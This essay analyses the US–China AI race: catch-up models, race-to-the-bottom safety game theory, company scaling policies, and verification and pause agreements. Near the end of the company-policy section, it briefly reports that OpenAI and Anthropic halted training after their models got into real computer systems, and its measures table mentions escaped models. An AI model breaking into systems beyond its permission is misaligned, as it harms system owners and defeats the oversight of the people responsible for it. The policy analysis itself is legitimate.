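The gap is clearer in hacking. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's newest model, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not exploit any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The headline of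 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation.

That is plausible, because the safeguards on public American models block advanced hacking requests and so leave fewer answers to copy. It isn't conclusive, though, since DeepSeek V4 was also far behind on software and abstract reasoning, where American models answer freely, and a shortage of chips for training on long tasks could produce a similar gap. Kimi K3 was also clearly better than GLM-5.2, which came out a month earlier and reached only step 11.

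Unlike distillation, smuggled and rented chips let the follower do more research of its own, so in Gan's equation they raise $a$ and don't change $\delta$. That research doesn't slow down when the leader does. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But sales of smuggled chips aren't reported, so outsiders can only guess how much Chinese research depends on them.

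The equation does not describe theft well. Gan assumes that ideas spread gradually, which is roughly what happens when a former employee takes them to a rival. But a thief who copies the weights of the leader's best model closes the whole gap at once, rather than over 12 months. A leader that pauses to improve its security might therefore lose less than the equation implies, because it also lowers the chance of having its whole lead stolen.

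### The case that Chinese progress is largely China's own

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that distillation campaigns are serious, but argues that they don't fully explain how good Chinese models are, because distillation can improve a model only so far. American researchers also recognize genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers and technical reports, and as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Chinese labs deny relying on distillation.

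Prices support the same view. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, an American model with similar hacking ability, on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Engineers can improve a model's answers by training it on copied ones, but that doesn't show them how to run it cheaply. DeepSeek's engineering may be less efficient than its price suggests, since a company can sell below cost to win customers.

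Gan's model is consistent with part of this argument. In the equation, diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes, so a follower never catches up by copying alone. Diffusion also includes published research and hiring, so Brookings could be right that distillation explains only a modest part of China's progress, even if diffusion as a whole explains most of it.

A different estimate comes from computing power. Sheehan, cited in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), traces China's reliance on distillation to its limited computing, which is about a tenth of America's. Under the square-root rule, a tenth of the computing supports about 32% of the leader's research pace. If Chinese companies still keep up, and diffusion supplies the other 68%, the catch-up time is about ten months in the constant-speed version. Some of that 68% probably comes from Chinese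 engineers getting more out of each chip, which would shorten the catch-up time.

The steady gap doesn't settle the dispute, because a follower that copies will trail at a roughly constant distance, and so will an independent one that happens to move at the same speed. We could tell them apart by watching what happens when the leader slows down or becomes harder to copy, but American companies have never slowed down long enough for anyone to see.

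### Would slower or more guarded American releases slow China?

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, a news summary published in September 2026, compares the US to a speedboat and China to a water skier who slows down when the boat does.

In Gan's equations, a modest slowdown by the leader eventually slows the follower too. If the leader permanently slows by 10%, a follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion gains some ground and then also ends up 10% slower. A follower that gets a quarter of its progress from diffusion also slows eventually, but only after the lead has shrunk to four months. If the leader halts completely, the first follower keeps going at about a fifth of its old speed even with nothing left to copy, because it makes some progress of its own. If it overtakes the leader, the halt no longer limits its progress.

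Slowing research and guarding results are separate policies, and guarding looks much better for the leader. In the simulation, halving the rate of diffusion extends catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months. These figures apply if the leader stops immediately. If it keeps going, the gap has time to widen, and in the constant-speed version halving diffusion eventually doubles a six-month lead.

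Anthropic believes closing the export-control loopholes and disrupting distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With Gan's numbers, nearly all of that would have to come from less copying. Even if China did no research of its own, the lead would settle at about 7.5 months. A 24-month lead would require cutting diffusion by three-quarters. Copying would account for a different share if China did more of its own research than Gan assumes.

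A rule that delays public releases without slowing research may even lengthen the lead. Gan doesn't separate a company's public models from its internal ones, but the equation can be extended to do this. Suppose the follower can copy only released models, and every release is delayed by a month. The follower is then always copying models that are a month older, and it eventually settles a month further behind, so a six-month lead becomes a seven-month lead. If half of the diffusion happens through papers, hiring and leaks instead, the lead grows by half a month. Evaluators who compare public models by release date would miss this change, because the American models they test would also be a month late.

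These gains depend on customers staying. The House report finds that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customizable and close to the frontier in performance. It also finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. An American company that withholds or delays its best model gives some customers a reason to switch. Their payments would support Chinese research, increasing the part of China's progress that doesn't depend on copying.

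Recent events may test Gan's assumption about how much Chinese labs rely on copying. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as export controls take effect and American companies crack down on distillation. In the constant-speed version, a nine-month gap would mean diffusion had fallen by about a third. If the gap stays near six or seven months although copying is much harder, Chinese labs probably do more of their own work than Gan assumes, and the US would lose its lead faster if it slowed down. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the limits on chips tightened at about the same time.

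## If one competitor pays for safety, do the others follow or speed up?

A real rival would respond to what the leader does, but the catch-up arithmetic assumes that the follower always runs at full speed. In the models below, a rival usually matches part of a competitor's added safety effort, and matches less of it when other competitors are still racing. In an experiment, people took more risks just after their opponent had taken one. Two leading American developers have stated in writing that their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do.

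### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that many later papers build on. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team finishes.

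A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. The number $e$ stands for enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If team A finishes first with probability $p_A$, its expected payoff against team B is

$u_A = p_A s_A + (1-p_A)\,s_B\,(1-e)$

Suppose $\mu = 1$, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. The table follows from the formula.

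| A's safety | B's safety | A finishes first | A's payoff | B's payoff | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 1 (bound in advance) | 0.82 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |

If both teams start at total safety, A gains by cutting safety a little, because its better chance of winning outweighs the added danger. B then does better by matching the cut than by staying at total safety. The cuts stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the added danger of a further cut would outweigh A's better chance of winning. Each team ends up with half the payoff it would have had if neither had cut.

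In general, a small cut of size $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, which is worth $s \times e$ to it, and costs it $\varepsilon/n$ in added danger when there are $n$ teams. The two balance at

$s = \dfrac{\mu}{e\,n}$

or at total safety if that number is above 1. Five teams would stop at 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. If two teams had an enmity of only 0.5, they would not cut at all.

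The last row shows what happens if A commits to total safety and B believes it. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, since they solve only for teams that choose freely. B's best reply is a safety level of 0.82. It follows most of the way because it no longer needs to cut much safety to win. A's payoff also rises, from 0.25 in the free race to 0.33. But this gain depends on skill mattering a good deal. If $\mu$ falls to 0.25, so that cutting corners counts for far more than skill, committing lowers A's payoff by about a third.

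In the model, a larger lead also allows more safety. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one can win with a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the other team. A rule that used up half of that lead would also halve the safety level the leader could maintain. With two teams and the numbers above, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when both are ignorant of capabilities. Emery-Xu and others later found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

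### When cheaper computing buys safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a budget to this picture. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is $p = B X_p^{\beta}$ and safety is

$s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing spent on each, $A$ and $B$ are constants, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well each kind of spending pays off. Here $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s = 3$ means a 75% chance. The number $\theta$ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable, and the paper treats a high value as a large safety tax.

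If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by $k$, its safety odds change by a factor of $k^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose cheaper computing lets each developer do four times as much of both, and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. Performance doubles. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 75% to 81%. If $\theta$ is 2, it falls to 60%, because the higher performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing therefore raises safety only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$. Above that value, a higher price would make everyone safer.

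The result changes when only one developer gets the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm: when one developer was twice as productive and the safety tax was high, a subsidy that halved the price of safety led to less safety than no subsidy. Helping a developer that fears disaster more can also backfire, because its less cautious rival then cuts corners on safety to keep up.

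American export controls act similarly on the other side, making computing more expensive for Chinese developers. Jensen and colleagues did not model that case, but their results suggest that a control too weak to make the follower drop out might lead it to spend less on safety. They checked their claims by solving the model at many combinations of values, but did not prove them. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for a frontier model.

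### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Gan's model of racing companies adds a timeline to the same problem. Three companies must make the same progress to reach AI that outperforms human scientists. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

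Three racing companies finish in 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. The timelines differ because a racing company needs a much larger safety gain to accept delay. Together, the three would accept a month's delay for a 0.25-point cut in the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, while a racing company would require 8.3 points. This is because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and, mainly, because it fears losing the prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Under the common rule all three finish together, so none can win the prize by going faster.

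Now suppose one company adopts the common rule's pace by itself.

| Case | Share of computing for research | Length of the journey (months) | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The rivals slow down, but arrive only about two months later than before. Restraining one company achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring, and that company's chance of the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. (The 20 months and the one in eighty follow from the paper's equations.) A milder restraint, to 10% of computing, achieves 30% of the risk reduction that the same rule would bring if it applied to everyone.

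Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how many there are. For a small act of restraint, Gan finds that they slow if

$\Pi/B > N(N-2)$

where $\Pi$ is the prize, $B$ is what each company is worth without it, and $N$ is the number of companies. With two competitors the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows a little. It already has better than even odds once the other falls back, and extra speed adds less to them. With four competitors the prize must be worth more than eight times $B$, and below that the other three speed up. A contest between two governments would be the favourable case if each could control its own companies, but several American and Chinese companies each choosing for themselves are closer to the other one.

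This response, in which the follower chooses to ease off, is separate from the slowdown it can't avoid when it has less to copy.

Most of the inputs are assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the size of the prize. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend 50% of their computing on research. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced at that speed, but it can't show that they do. If full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and by the paper's formula the journey would take about 48 months.

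Safety requirements can make racing companies go faster. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25% of its computing on safety, each raises its research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because no real company could leave itself without computing for customers. But the effect explains Gan's doubts about the White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord asks for internal controls and outside auditors but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from hurrying.

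### People in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies in a technology race. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

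A winner could still lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives the average payoff, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round game, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
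|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Always playing Unsafe earns more points than always playing Safe against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, at every level of risk. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, it earns more only in the 10% group. But playing Unsafe once is enough to beat a Safe opponent. In the 60% group, doing so carries a 6.7% risk and earns about 103 points on average, and even in the 90% group it earns 99.

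The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' taste for gambling, measured separately, didn't predict their choices in the race.

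The opponent's last move predicted players' choices. After an opponent played Unsafe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 84% to 90% higher, at least when the player had been Safe and the race was about level. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%.

The finding in the title is weaker. In the raw data, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the full analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one version, which was barely significant, and by 27% in another, which wasn't significant. Both figures apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that each step behind slightly lowered the odds. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers chose it after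 seeing their registered predictions fail.

The behavior of online players is some evidence about reciprocity, since people in repeated games of trust also tend to copy each other's last move. It's a poor guide to how much danger a company or a state would accept. A player risked at most a few pounds over 20 minutes, while a company has a board, regulators and years to change its mind. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. An accident hurt only the winner, which is more like a product recall than the shared disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where one team's carelessness also harms a cautious rival.

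### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

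The earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures for the whole industry, about which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

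An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

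The change at Anthropic fits the race models, but competition may not be the whole reason. The company also wrote that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and an automatic pause is hard to operate without such tests. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up, arguing over whether its earlier statements had promised a pause regardless of rivals. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free under the new policy to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it halted some of its training that summer.

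Conditional promises can also help. A company that will accept strict rules once its rivals do is easier to bring into a common agreement than one that refuses them. But each company can wait for the others to go first, and each has to be able to check what the others are doing. A trusted regime would also make safety cheaper. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers, but developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as such attackers. If American and Chinese companies both joined, each side could spend less on guarding its models against the other.

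### How safety can spread

Customers can reverse the incentive to cut corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. In their model this is a low or negative $\theta$, and developers keep safety high even when they are close together in the race. A rival that sees a safe product sell well has a reason to copy its safety as well as its performance. Customer pressure works best against dangers to the buyer. A customer gains little from a safeguard that protects strangers from a hacking tool, and may even prefer the product without it.

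Insurers could add pressure by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. In the race experiment, though, raising a winner's maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% barely changed how often people played Unsafe. To change behavior, a premium would have to be large compared with the prize, and no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

So far, government regulation has the best record of getting competitors to follow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A developer that adopts safety measures early can therefore shape rules that its competitors must later follow, and so regain some of the advantage it gave up. Anthropic says it hopes to spread its industry-wide measures partly by setting an example and arguing for policy.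 But the three laws are American and European, and none of them governs what a Chinese company trains in China for Chinese customers.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training within a few weeks of each other. Each did so after its own models had got into real computer systems, so the halts are poor evidence that either company was responding to the other's restraint.

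## When does a rule written the same for both countries weigh more on one?

Under a joint agreement, neither the United States nor China would have to adopt safety requirements first, but the agreement could still change the balance between them. The two countries start with different capabilities, stocks of chips and political systems, so the same rule burdens them unequally. Some of these differences hurt the United States and others hurt China, so each government can suspect that the same draft favors the other.

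### Thresholds that only one side has reached

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, had tested well behind the best American models. If both governments had ordered any developer whose model crossed that threshold to halt research for two months that autumn, probably only an American company would have stopped.

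The loss may be temporary. Suppose the American company is seven months ahead, both companies advance at the same steady pace, and neither copies the other. The American company's two-month halt cuts the gap to five months. The gap stays there until the Chinese company reaches the threshold, seven months after the American one did, and halts for two months as well. The gap then returns to seven months, but only if the rule is still in force and the Chinese company obeys it. The leader also keeps meeting new thresholds first. Whenever it has passed two that the follower hasn't, the gap is four months smaller than it would otherwise be.

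A threshold stated in computing power might never affect the country that is behind. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). At that rate, a Chinese company that matches an American model seven months later needs about 53% as much computing power. If the threshold is just below what the American model used, the Chinese company can build an equally capable model without reaching it.

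### Who can hide violations more easily?

Chips are easier to find than research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that engineers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A ban on research would therefore depend heavily on what people disclose. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including interviews with researchers, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects.

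Whistleblowing probably makes American violations easier to discover, though Scher doesn't compare the two countries. An American engineer can go to Congress, a court or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a far greater personal risk. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help Chinese engineers more because they face the greater risk.

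The United States, on the other hand, has more chips to hide. Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a joint regulatory system in which each country's inspectors monitor the other's data centers. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, the planners estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose each country hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips, and China has a tenth of America's computing power. America's hidden chips would then equal 15% of China's entire stock. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, a secret American project would do research about three times as fast as a secret Chinese one. The same 1.5% tolerance would therefore allow the country with more chips a much bigger secret project.

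Scher and colleagues write that if governments relied on voluntary declarations, each would assume the other was hiding chips, which could undermine the whole agreement.

### Who has computing to spare?

American companies can afford safety work more easily than Chinese ones. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chan also wrote that export controls and limited capital left Chinese labs, particularly startups, short of computing power.

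Suppose a rule requires every frontier developer to set aside 5,000 chips for monitoring and testing. An American company with 100,000 research chips gives up 5% of them, and its research slows by about 2.5% under the square-root rule. A Chinese company with 10,000 gives up half and slows by 29%. The numbers are invented, but a fixed requirement always takes a larger share of the smaller company's chips.

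A rule that sets a percentage is fairer. If both companies must move a fifth of their research chips to safety work, both slow by about 11%. In the constant-speed version of Gan's catch-up equation, an equal percentage slowdown does not change the lead in months, even though the follower still copies the leader. But the American company can more easily buy replacements for the chips it gave up, while export controls make that harder for the Chinese one. The American lead starts to grow once those replacements are bought.

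### What inspectors learn

Inspection weighs more on the leader because it has more to reveal. Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors inside high-risk organizations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Under the same rule, an auditor at OpenAI would see methods several months ahead of those at DeepSeek. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

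Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. As a rough estimate from the catch-up equation, a six-month lead would shrink to 4.8 months and stay there if both countries kept developing AI and inspection let the follower absorb the leader's methods 25% faster.

Better tools could reduce the leak. Scher describes AI systems that would read a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether it contains forbidden research. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read all the code and that the company hadn't tricked it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with such a system, each government would have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and trust that its rival wouldn't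 use inspections to collect intelligence.

### Caps, freezes and the Chinese objection

Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requiring approval for runs above $10^{22}$. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so neither company could train those models again. But people could keep using existing models, so the United States would keep the best ones, while a Chinese company that had expected to build something better next year would have to stop.

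In its strongest form, the Chinese objection that slowing down serves the leader is that the countries that got ahead without limits now want to limit everybody, while they hold the best models and most of the chips. American export controls would presumably also stay in place. Chinese state media's suspicion of American motives fits this argument, as does Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers may need to speed up first.

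Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up the American lead. Each side can sincerely complain that the treaty sets it back, because each compares it with a different future. Suppose the United States leads by seven months, Washington expects the lead to grow to nine, and Beijing expects to narrow it to four. A freeze at seven would leave the American lead two months smaller than Washington expected and three months larger than Beijing expected. Both sides would therefore think they had lost, even if they agreed on the treaty's wording and the size of today's gap.

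*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if training were capped but research were not banned, progress would continue through better algorithms and data. If both countries can reach the cap, extra chips no longer help the leader train a bigger model. The follower can still copy, so if the two were equally good at research, the gap would halve about every five months at the diffusion rate in Gan's constant-speed example. The Chinese objection is therefore persuasive against a complete freeze but weak against this kind of cap.

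### The naval ratios of 1922

Naval powers had a similar dispute over what counted as equal treatment. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed that the main powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had, and keep roughly the existing balance. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

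Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American figure. Its planners thought that was the minimum needed to defend home waters against an American fleet crossing the Pacific. The Americans thought existing strength was the fair basis. They also knew how far Japan would go, because American codebreakers were reading the delegation's messages from Tokyo. Japan accepted 60%, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build up their bases on certain islands in the western Pacific.

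The treaty ended the battleship race for more than a decade, though the powers went on competing in cruisers until a 1930 treaty limited those as well. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. By 1934 Japan wanted the same maximum tonnage for everyone, and the Americans and British refused. They had to defend more than one ocean, so an identical limit would have left Japan stronger in the Pacific. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

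Each side had a definition of equality that suited it. A ratio preserved the existing balance, but the country with the smaller number saw it as a permanent insult. A common limit, with the same number for everyone, would have shifted the balance toward Japan. Negotiators over AI chips would face the same choice between a proportional limit, which would preserve the American advantage, and an identical limit, which would remove much of it.

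### Which measures would change the gap?

The table sorts eight measures by their likely effect on the capability gap, assuming both countries adopt the same text and mostly obey it. Entries marked "Judgment" rest on the reason given in the row, and those marked "Model" follow from Gan's equations with illustrative numbers.

| Measure | Likely effect on the gap | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
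| Incident hotline | Almost none | A warning about an escaped model takes a few officials and says little about how to build one | Judgment |
| Shared testing methods | None, or slightly smaller | The follower saves work, and a test for an ability can hint at how to produce it | Judgment |
| Protection of model weights | Larger | The leader has more worth stealing, and a theft could close the whole gap at once | Judgment |
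| Pre-deployment evaluation | Slightly smaller at first | Research mostly continues during tests, but the leader's models meet new requirements first | Judgment |
| Minimum share of computing for safety research | None if customers give up the computing; same lead in months if both cut research by the same percentage | Research keeps its chips in the first case, and both sides slow equally in the second | Model |
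| Deployment limits | Slightly larger | The follower has fewer new models to copy, though the leader may lose customers | Judgment, supported by the model |
| Computing cap | Smaller | An identical cap removes the advantage of having more chips | Judgment, supported by the model |
| Full pause | Stays at today's size | Neither side advances, so whoever expected to gain ground loses it | Model |

The hotline and shared testing methods are the easiest to sign, but they do the least to slow anything. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) note that the United States and the Soviet Union set up nuclear hotlines and signed arms control agreements while competing for dominance. They suggest that the United States and China could verify AI commitments by tracking computing power, and they point to the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which the superpowers tested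 ways to verify nuclear treaties.

Of the measures in the table that don't shift the balance, the minimum safety share is probably the most useful. It would shift the balance, though, if one side could draw on the computing it uses to serve customers while the other had to take it from research.

### A pause that both countries obey

During a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. The joint pause is hardly safer than the one-sided pause, but the leader keeps its lead and can pause for longer. After a 24-month mutual pause, the chance is 7%. It is 79% if the danger lasts until both countries have reached the most advanced systems, because the follower's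 safety research is slower.

Each country's stock of chips keeps growing while both obey the pause, fast enough in Gan's model to double research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year can do its own research twice as fast as it could have on the first day. Copying the leader doesn't speed up in the same way, so the time the follower needs to catch the frozen leader falls from 12 months to 8.6 rather than to six. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs 5.7 months.

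A country that can respond in time has little to fear from cheating, so catch-up time matters for deterrence. Gan uses a small game to calculate how much monitoring deterrence requires, with four possible payoffs on a made-up scale. If both countries race, each gets 1.0, and if both obey a pause, each gets 2.5. A country that secretly advances during the pause and isn't caught in time gets 3.2, while the other gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both race again, for 1.0 each.

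Let $p$ be the chance that monitors find the cheating in time. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

$2.5 \ge 1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p)$, so $p \ge 0.32$

A one-in-three chance of detection is enough, because a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of the pause. If monitors find cheaters at an average rate of $m$ per month, the chance that they do so within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. The required rate is then

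$m \ge 0.383 / w$

where $w$ is the time available to find the cheating and respond, which for a cheating follower is the catch-up time. When that time halves, the required rate doubles. Monitoring costs each country $27m$ on the same scale, and the pause is worth only $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$ more than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for it.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up if it cheats (months) | Average time in which monitors must be able to find cheating (months) | Cost of that monitoring to each country |
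|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9. From then on, both governments would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring, even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed. A detection standard that was strict enough at the start also becomes too loose. If a follower starts cheating in month 12 and monitors take ten months to notice, the monitors meet a one-year standard, but the follower has caught up by then.

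Cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer. If the cost per unit halves, the agreement holds for as long as Gan's calculation applies, until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. If the cost doubles, neither country would sign. The result also depends on how fast each side can respond. If a country needs one month to restart its program after a warning, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9.

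Matched safety research also makes the agreement last longer. The follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and monitors check that along with the pause. The game assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe under cooperation, which Gan lowers to 6.8% by applying a simulated 32% cut in risk. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

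Stopping the growth of chips would also stop the follower's catch-up time from falling, since it falls only because the follower's stock of chips grows. But it would create a different inequality by freezing China's much smaller stock of chips along with its models.

In Gan's model, an agreement can also fail because violations are easier to hide in one country. If the same spending on monitoring caught violations there only half as often, deterring that country would take twice as much monitoring. That would cost about 1.72 at the start of the pause, more than the 1.5 either side gains, so the agreement would never take effect.

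The game assumes that each country would get half of the control over advanced AI if the two raced. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. If the leader expected 45%, it would last until month 25.7. An agreement therefore lasts longer when the weaker side has a substantial stake in it. Agreements between near equals are harder in the same game, because each side has less time to respond to a secret advance. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

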